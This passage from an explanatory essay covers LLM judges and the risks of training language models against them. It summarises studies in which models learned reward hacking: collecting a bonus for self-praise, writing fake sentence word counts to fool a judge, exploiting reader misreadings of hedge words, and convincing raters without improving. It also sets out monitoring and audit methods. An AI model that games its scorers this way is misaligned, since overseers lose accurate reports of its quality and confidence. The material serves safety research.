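The two studies seem to disagree because their tasks differ. The 2024 study added a phrase to a short answer and had the judge mark it correct or incorrect, while Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite whole texts and had the judge grade them. The judges' age does not explain the disagreement, because GPT-4o mini, from the same generation as GPT-4o, raised its scores the most after hedging in Xu and colleagues' tests. A council therefore cannot assume that direct judges generally score hedged answers lower or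 higher, and has to test its own judge on the kind of answer it will receive.

### Fluent answers written from thin context

Every direct judge did poorly on the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from little context. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, enough to move an answer from the middle of the ranking to about the 88th percentile. GPT-5-mini scored them 1.01 standard deviations higher. Both judges also scored Haiku's versions above the originals on the general questions and on one of the two sets of summaries.

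The judges may have been partly right on the medical questions, although Xu and colleagues treat these results as failures. The thin context was the question itself, and Haiku could draw on its own medical knowledge. The originals were also machine-generated, so some of the replacements may have been better. A change is a degradation only if the new text contains less information than the old one, which isn't guaranteed when a capable model writes the new text.

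The conference reviews are a fairer test, because nobody can tell from an abstract whether a paper's proofs and experiments are sound. For these papers, the three newer judges gave similar scores to the full reviews and to reviews based on the abstract, with changes between +0.03 and +0.18. With such a judge, the adviser could skip the inspection and have a language model write her report from the bridge's public description. Other data were less discouraging, and on one set of student reviews these judges marked the thin versions down by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

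These tests also hint at whether judges favor their own writing, a bias for which *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues. Haiku wrote all the thin answers. On the medical questions, the score Haiku gave them as a judge rose by 1.21, compared with 1.18 for Sonnet, which comes from the same company, and 1.01 for GPT-5-mini. The order was the same on three other datasets. But GPT-5-mini showed most of the same rise on the medical questions, and it penalized the thin answers less than Haiku did on the two datasets where they did badly. If Haiku favors its own text, the effect in these data is small compared with the rise the judges share.

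To measure the bias properly, an auditor needs two models that both write and judge. Suppose model A gives its own texts an average of 8 and model B's texts 6, while B gives A's texts 7 and its own 6.5. A's texts may be better, since both models score them higher, but their lead is 2 points in A's scores and only 0.5 in B's. The difference of 1.5 is the two models' combined bias toward their own texts.

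### Why subtracting an unrelated comparison helps

The statement-by-statement method, which Xu and colleagues introduce, had the best overall record in the audit. It breaks the second engineer's report into short statements and asks a language model which of them the adviser's report supports. It then does the same with statements from reports on other bridges. The score is

(share of the second engineer's statements supported) − (share of the other reports' statements supported)

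If her report supports 60% of his statements and 20% of the others, she scores 0.4. Suppose she adds "Regular maintenance is advisable", and both shares rise by five points because engineers write this about every bridge. Her score stays at 0.4. Polish and a confident tone also leave the score unchanged if they make the model credit both kinds of statement more often by the same amount.

This method had no failures in the manipulation tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the language work, whereas Haiku failed 20 as a direct judge. Using the stronger Sonnet as the direct judge reduced the failures only to 18, so how the council uses a model can matter more than which model it uses.

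The method's average correlation with human ratings was 0.28, compared with 0.48 for the best judge. On the reviews from Wu and Hartline's classes, it was 0.20 compared with 0.54. The method also gives the adviser no credit for finding a fault that the second engineer missed. The lower correlation seems worth accepting if the score decides what the adviser earns, but a direct judge is probably the better choice if the council wants to sort old reports whose authors never knew about the score.

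### A score that ignores the verdict

The full-report method also passed all 30 manipulation tests, but it failed 15 of the 37 degradation tests. It uses a language model to judge whether two whole reports describe the same item, such as the same bridge. This catches an answer to the wrong question. On the conference reviews, swapping in a review of a different paper lowered the score by nearly nine standard deviations. But reversing the verdict lowered it by only 0.05 on those reviews and 0.01 on one set of student reviews, and neither drop was significant. Two reviews are still recognizably about the same paper when one recommends acceptance and the other rejection.

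An adviser scored this way has little reason to report what she found, because she can call faulty foundations sound and still score well as long as her report is clearly about this bridge. The statement-by-statement method penalized the reversed verdict on all three sets of reviews, because a reversed report no longer supports the statements that contain the verdict.

Some degradations raised the full-report score. Compressing the answers to a tenth of their length raised it by 0.34 standard deviations on the medical questions and by 0.19 on one set of summaries. The audit counts these as failed degradation tests and leaves them out of the 30 manipulation tests. But an answering model can raise its score with either kind of change. A better rule would be that no change from either list may raise the score unless it adds information.

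### What a pass means

Passing a manipulation test means only that the score did not rise significantly. When Xu and colleagues added filler to the reviews from Wu and Hartline's classes, the three reference-based scores rose by almost the same amount.

| Scoring method | Change after adding filler, in standard deviations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.06 ± 0.05 | Failed |
| Total variation, statement by statement | 0.05 ± 0.06 | Passed |
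| Total variation, full report | 0.05 ± 0.14 | Passed |

GEM failed because its scores were precise enough to show a small rise. The full-report scores are so noisy that if filler truly raised them by 0.10, the test would detect the rise less than half the time. Noise therefore makes it easier to pass the manipulation tests, which require no significant rise, and harder to pass the degradation tests, which require a significant fall. This probably partly explains why the full-report method failed none of the manipulation tests but 15 of the degradation tests.

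The auditor can remove this advantage by choosing the largest rise she would tolerate, say 0.05, and passing a method only if the whole margin of error is below that limit. None of the three methods in the table would pass. To shrink the full-report method's margin from 0.14 to 0.05, she would need about eight times as many answers, or about 1,600 per test instead of the roughly 200 that Xu and colleagues used for the larger datasets. Repeating the model's judgments and comparing each answer with more unrelated references would also reduce the noise.

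GEM's failures were mostly small. Rephrasing raised its scores on the conference reviews by 0.07, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a direct judge. Counting failures gives these two results equal weight, which makes GEM look more vulnerable than it is. All four judges are older than the best current models. The three newer ones failed fewer tests than GPT-4o mini, but each still failed at least 18 of 30, so there is little reason to assume, without testing them, that later models would pass.

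### Auditing a proper score for text

Xu and colleagues did not test a proper score. An auditor of one has to adjust their procedure, because a change in stated confidence can legitimately raise the score. Suppose a manipulation strengthens an adviser's wording, so that the model's reading of her claims goes from 0.7 to 0.9. If 70% of those claims come true, her average Brier score falls. But if she is underconfident and 85% of them come true, it rises from 0.85 to 0.87. The scoring rule is working correctly in both cases, so the auditor has to check how often claims with each reading come true before treating a rise as a failure.

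She can test changes that shouldn't affect the stated probability by comparing the readings directly, without waiting for outcomes. Adding filler, making the introduction more cheerful or paraphrasing the answer shouldn't change the reading for the opening date. Deleting the only sentence about the budget should return the budget reading to the prior. She can also replace a clear forecast with the evasive "The opening date will reflect the progress made this spring" and compare the readings for bridges that later opened on time with those for bridges that didn't. If they differ, the scoring model is using information that the adviser never gave.

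### Searching for changes that work

A fixed list of manipulations can only reveal weaknesses its author thought of, and a small change to the list can alter the result. The paper that introduced GEM found no significant rise in the score after rephrasing conference reviews, while Xu and colleagues found a significant rise on newer reviews. They suspect that their rephrasing was stronger because their instructions also let the model reorganize the review, which may have made it easier to match to the reference.

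They recommend adding *adaptive tests*, in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score. For example, a language model could propose 100 rewrites of a report, keep those that score best, and start the next round from them. Suppose rewrites change the score by −0.1 standard deviations on average, with a spread of 0.1. About five in six would lower the score, so testing one typical rewrite would reveal no problem. But the best of 100 would raise the score by about 0.15. An answering model needs to find only one such rewrite, and can keep using it if it also works on other reports.

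Part of the apparent gain would be luck, because choosing the highest of 100 noisy scores also selects for errors that raise the score. The auditor should rescore the winning rewrites with fresh judgments, then apply the same kind of change to reports that weren't used in the search.

The auditor also has to confirm that the winning rewrites add no information. A rewriting model that knows about bridges might insert a true and relevant fact, which should raise the score. To check for this, she could give one group of readers the original report and another group the rewrite, then ask both the same questions about the bridge. If the rewrite scores higher but its readers answer no more accurately, the search has probably found a real weakness in the scoring.

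## Training an answering model against the scoring model

An audit tests a limited number of changes on a limited number of answers, while training can score hundreds of thousands of answers. After each batch, training makes whatever scored better more probable, including wording that the scoring model misreads. This can happen even if the answering model has no plan to deceive anyone.

### What a check before training can miss

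Mahmoud and colleagues compared two marking models before and during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 10.3%. The researchers then trained an answering model on GPT-4o-mini's marks and, every 25 steps, checked the criteria that had newly earned credit. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. When GPT-OSS-120B did the marking, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The nine-point gap in agreement before training did not show that the weaker marking model would get worse as training went on.

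A short trial run can be just as misleading. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in a judge. In one version, the judge added a bonus whenever an answer praised itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the biased score and separately recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the unbiased score stalled or fell. It started doing so between steps 68 and 478, so a 60-step trial would not have shown the problem. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones.

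The bias also did lasting harm to the model's performance. On a set of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Training for a reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first full system for training a model with a proper score on ordinary prose. It calls a model *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if the model's text leads that reader to calibrated forecasts. For example, answers the reader gives a probability of 70% should be right 70% of the time. The same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another. Honesty alone doesn't meet this definition, because the reader's probabilities have to match how often the answers are right, not just what the answering model believes.

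Each round of training has four steps.

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Have the answering model write the paragraph.
3. Give the question and the paragraph to a reader, which lists the answers that the paragraph suggests and assigns each a probability.
4. Reward the answering model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

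By the closest-reading result, the answering model does best if the reader recovers its own probabilities from the paragraph.

The answering model was Llama 2 7B, which at first rarely expressed doubt. Training can reward hedged paragraphs only if the model sometimes writes them, so Band and colleagues first taught it to hedge. They sampled eight paragraphs on each topic and had Claude 2 combine them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how many of the eight contained each claim. They then trained Llama to imitate the combined paragraphs.

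The researchers used Claude 2 as a stand-in for a human reader, with instructions to ignore any prior knowledge of the answer. Running Claude on every training paragraph would have cost too much, so they trained two smaller models to imitate it, one to list the answers and one to assign the probabilities. This *surrogate reader* was trained on Claude's outputs for paragraphs written before the reward-based training. It then supplied the rewards for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or 768,000 paragraphs in total.

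The comparison model started from the same base model, but its training rewarded only correct answers. The table gives results on new trivia questions. To calculate the calibration error, Band and colleagues grouped the forecasts by the probability of the reader's top answer, then averaged the gaps between that probability and the share of top answers that were right.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, Claude as reader | Calibration error, Claude | Accuracy, people as readers | Calibration error, people |
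|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitating combined paragraphs | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Then rewarded through the surrogate reader | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The model trained through the surrogate was about as accurate as the comparison model and far better calibrated, whether people or Claude read the answers. Most of the improvement in calibration came from imitation. The comparison model rarely stated doubt, so its calibration error is the share of its answers that were wrong.

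The agreement between people and Claude is encouraging, but Band and colleagues dropped five of their 15 human readers for agreeing too little with Claude, which removed some of the people most likely to understand the paragraphs differently. Many of the model's confidence statements were also percentages, which leave little room for disagreement. The results therefore show that a model can learn to state useful numbers in prose, but provide little evidence about words like "probably".

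Calibration was worse on unfamiliar topics. With Claude as the reader, the calibration error was 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones, although the comparison model did worse on both. On short biographies, 46.8% of the trained model's claims were correct, compared with 39.9% of the comparison model's. Band and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the trained model making less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

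### Text that makes every answer look likely

The surrogate reader assigned each answer a probability separately, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. Suppose the adviser thinks the bridge has a 0.7 chance of opening in June and a 0.3 chance of opening in July. An honest report has an expected logarithmic score of −0.61. She could instead write that there is every sign of a June opening and every sign of a July one. If the surrogate then assigns each month a probability of 0.95, she scores −0.05 whichever month the bridge opens. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper only for probabilities that add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.9.

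Band and colleagues closed this loophole by subtracting a penalty:

reward = log(probability of the correct answer) − λ · |1 − sum of the probabilities|

They used λ = 5, so the evasive text loses another 4.5 points and scores −4.55.

They prove that this reward is strictly proper if λ is greater than 1. This is because raising every probability by 1% raises the logarithmic score by about 0.01, whatever the correct answer is, and raises the penalty by 0.01 · λ. If λ were 0.8, the adviser could inflate her probabilities by a quarter, to 0.875 and 0.375. She would gain 0.223 from the logarithm and lose 0.2 to the penalty, so her reward would rise by 0.023.

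The proof assumes that some text would lead the reader to the right probability for every possible answer. That may not hold for open questions. Suppose the adviser is 70% sure that a firm called Alder built the old bridge and has no idea who else it might have been. If she writes "Alder, with 70% confidence", the surrogate gives Alder 0.7 and every other firm zero. The total is 0.7, and the penalty is 1.5. If she writes "certainly Alder", there is no penalty. The training set a minimum of 0.0001 for the correct answer's probability, so these are her scores:

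| What she writes | Score if it was Alder | Score if it was another firm |
|---|---|---|
| "Alder, with 70% confidence" | −1.86 | −10.71 |
| "Certainly Alder" | 0 | −9.21 |

False certainty scores better in both cases. The trained model still expressed a wide range of confidence levels on trivia questions, so this flaw can't have been the main influence on its answers there. A council that used the same formula could avoid the flaw by having the reader assign leftover probability to "some other answer".

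### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Even with a correct formula, the answering model can exploit the surrogate's errors. To limit this, Band and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting from the version that had learned to imitate the combined paragraphs. For each paragraph, they subtracted from the reward 0.1 times the logarithm of the ratio between the paragraph's probability under the current model and its probability under that earlier version. Averaged over paragraphs, this logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

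With this penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each text by exp(reward/0.1) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the invented dictionary from earlier, the scoring model converts "perhaps" to 0.7 and "probably" to 0.9. At a belief of 0.7, the expected logarithmic score is 0.154 higher for "perhaps" than for "probably", so training multiplies the odds of "perhaps" against "probably" by about 4.7. A model that started by using the two words equally often would end up writing "perhaps" 82% of the time. If it started by using "perhaps" in one answer per thousand, it would end up using the word in about five per thousand.

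The penalty can therefore keep an unusual wording rare if the wording brings only a small advantage. But it holds back honest improvements in the same way as tricks.

Earlier research on reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, suggests how much protection to expect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with one large "gold" reward model so that they could measure true quality cheaply. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences and then optimized answers for the proxies' scores. As the answers moved away from those of the starting model, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

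They measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence. When they simply picked the answer that the proxy liked best out of n, the gold score followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With reinforcement learning (the kind of training described here), the corresponding formula loses the whole gain at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results.

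A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best stopping distance must also depend on how many comparisons went into the proxy, so a council can't take that distance from someone else's experiment.

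### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

Human raters can replace the proxy. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback made language models better at convincing time-pressed raters that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

Judges that mark answers against a rubric have since shown the same pattern as Gao and colleagues' proxies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost 20 times as much to run. The scores from both judges rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. When they trained a model on science questions, the score from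 Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

Even if Claude is a stricter judge, a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. But Claude's errors could change as the answers change, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

To counter this, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always work. This reduced the decline on science questions from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. It slowed the exploitation but did not stop it, perhaps because the same judge still marked the remaining criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, which can complement changes made during training.

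Training on a judge's score can work. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems. The reward was a much larger model's probability that each answer was correct, calibrated on 1,024 labeled answers from other models. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when they used the answer key as the reward. Random rewards gave an insignificant gain of 0.65 points.

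They also recorded whether each training answer was correct, without using this as a reward, and saw no sign of exploitation. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and most of the exploitation in the other two studies began later. When they trained on problems that the small model usually failed, the judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% were correct. A judge calibrated on one set of answers may therefore be overconfident about another. Unlike a proper score, this reward encourages the model to give answers that look correct to the judge, not to state how sure it is.

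### Rewarding a separate report of failures

OpenAI has tested a different kind of reward for honesty. After answering, the model writes a *confession* that lists the requirements for the answer and whether it met them. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure does not lower the reward for the original answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the tasks set an exact word count for each sentence and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the failures.

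Barak and colleagues attribute this to how easy each text is to check. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, but the judge recognizes an honest admission nine times in ten, honesty earns more reward even though the judge is easy to fool. An honest model can point to the sentence with the wrong word count, and confirming one specific error is easier than searching for unknown ones.

The argument is weaker for an adviser's forecast, because in April there is no evidence that would confirm a belief of 0.7. The method also depends on the model knowing that it failed. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to leave out a failure when they were genuinely confused, and they note that a model may not report problems it wasn't asked about. Confessions could still help with part of the council's problem, for example if the adviser admitted that she never looked at the accounts.

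### Scoring a stated number against a verified answer

Other methods avoid the reading step by having the model state a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and its confidence, q, that the answer is right. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

This is the Brier-based reward that Chandak and colleagues used for their forecasting model before they added an extra point for accepted answers. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users who accept different levels of risk.

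Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic score would remove the incentive to answer correctly whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 0.65 chance of being right. If that chance is 0.5, giving the answer and honestly stating a confidence of 0.5 earns an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Giving an answer that the model knows is wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0. Band and colleagues could use the logarithm because their reward depends on the probability given to the correct answer, so a paragraph that suggests only wrong answers scores badly.

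Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with a model rewarded only for correct answers.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
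| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward seems to account for most of the improvement, since prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. On other subjects, the model trained with the reward still had a large calibration error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

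Training with stated numbers is also limited in practice because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. If it always writes 90% or 95%, it never receives the higher reward that 60% would have earned.

The main drawback of these rewards is their limited coverage. They need an answer that someone can verify, which is easy for mathematics and trivia but may take decades for the foundations of a bridge. They also usually cover only one answer and one number, so the rest of the prose can still mislead. *LoVeC* (2025) extends the approach to long texts by attaching a confidence score to each sentence, and lets the model revise the sentence and the score together. This covers more of the text, but the model can also raise its average by adding safe sentences, as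 the adviser could with "The bridge crosses the river".

### Monitoring for a private dialect

If the council trains a model on prose, it needs *held-out readers* to monitor the training. These are people or models that read the answers but don't contribute to the reward.

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred claims whose outcomes someone has verified by hand. Choose the held-out readers, including some people who will use the answers and a model from a different company than the training reader.
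2. Every 20 steps or so, have the current model write answers about these claims. Ask each reader for probabilities without revealing the outcomes.
3. Score all the readings with the same proper rule and the same outcomes.
4. Pause if the training reader's score rises while a held-out reader's falls by more than chance would explain. Then compare their readings phrase by phrase.

Suppose half the claims are ones to which the answering model gives a probability of 0.9, and the rest are ones to which it gives 0.7. Its beliefs are calibrated, and training does not change them. At first it uses ordinary English, writing "almost certainly" for 0.9 and "probably" for 0.7. After training it writes "probably" for 0.9 and "perhaps" for 0.7. In the invented dictionary, the readers understand these words as follows:

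| Wording | Training reader | Held-out readers |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certainly" | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| "probably" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "perhaps" | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The expected Brier scores are then:

| | Training reader | Held-out readers | Held-out readers, corrected by phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.828 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| After training | 0.850 | 0.785 | 0.850 |

The second column shows that people now understand the answers less well, although someone who saw only the first column would conclude that the answers had improved. If the council compares the same claims before and after, the fall in the second column should reach twice its standard error after about 50 claims.

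The last column helps identify the cause. The council calculates it by replacing each held-out reading with the share of claims that came true when the model used that phrase. After training, for example, 70% of the "perhaps" claims came true, so 0.7 replaces 0.4. The corrected score is the same before and after training, so the answers still separate more probable claims from less probable ones as well as they did. The model changed its wording without losing knowledge. If it had started writing the same vague sentence about every claim, the corrected score would have fallen to 0.84.

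The council should use this correction only for diagnosis. If it became part of the reward, it would accept the dialect as correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another warning sign, which requires no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is hidden. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap closely tracked the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of at least 0.91. With the weak marking model, the gap stopped narrowing around the time the stronger judges' scores stopped improving, although the training reward kept rising. The method shows when to stop training, but not which words or criteria the model is exploiting.

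### Mixing and updating the readers

The council could also reward the model for satisfying several readers at once. Suppose the reward is the average score from the training reader and a second reader who understands words as the held-out readers do. At a belief of 0.7, the expected losses are:

| Wording | Loss with training reader | Loss with second reader | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perhaps" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
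| "probably" | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| "about 70%" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answering model no longer gains from using "perhaps", and its best choice is the wording that both readers understand. The council should score each reader separately and then average the scores. If it averaged the readings first, a phrase that one reader took as 0.5 and the other as 0.9 would look perfect for an intended probability of 0.7, although it misinforms both. Repeated readings by the same model are different, because their disagreement is only noise and gives no information about the audience.

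Mixing readers removes misreadings specific to one reader, but not those they all share, such as language models' tendency to read "possible" as a higher probability than people do.

Updating the training reader addresses a different problem. Band and colleagues' surrogate had learned only from paragraphs written before the reward-based training began, so it may have had little practice with the kind of text it later rewarded. The council could pause training at intervals, collect people's readings of the model's latest answers and retrain the reader on them. If the model had started using "perhaps" often, the reader would learn that people take it to mean 0.4. But further training could then lead the model to exploit another misreading, so the council would have to keep updating the reader until training ends. Using a larger model's readings instead of people's would cost less, but the reader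 would learn that model's mistakes.

A held-out reader also loses its independence if the council uses it to make decisions about training. Band and colleagues used Claude's readings to train the surrogate and to choose the final model from five candidates. Their human readers were therefore a more independent test than Claude, though they removed five of them for disagreeing with Claude. A council that stops or restarts training whenever a held-out score falls should keep another group of readers for a final test.

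Changing the readers will not reveal errors in the labels. If the scoring side predictably labels a popular rumor as true, a model that learns to endorse the rumor in plain English will score well with every reader. Only the hand-checked outcomes can show that its answers have become less accurate.
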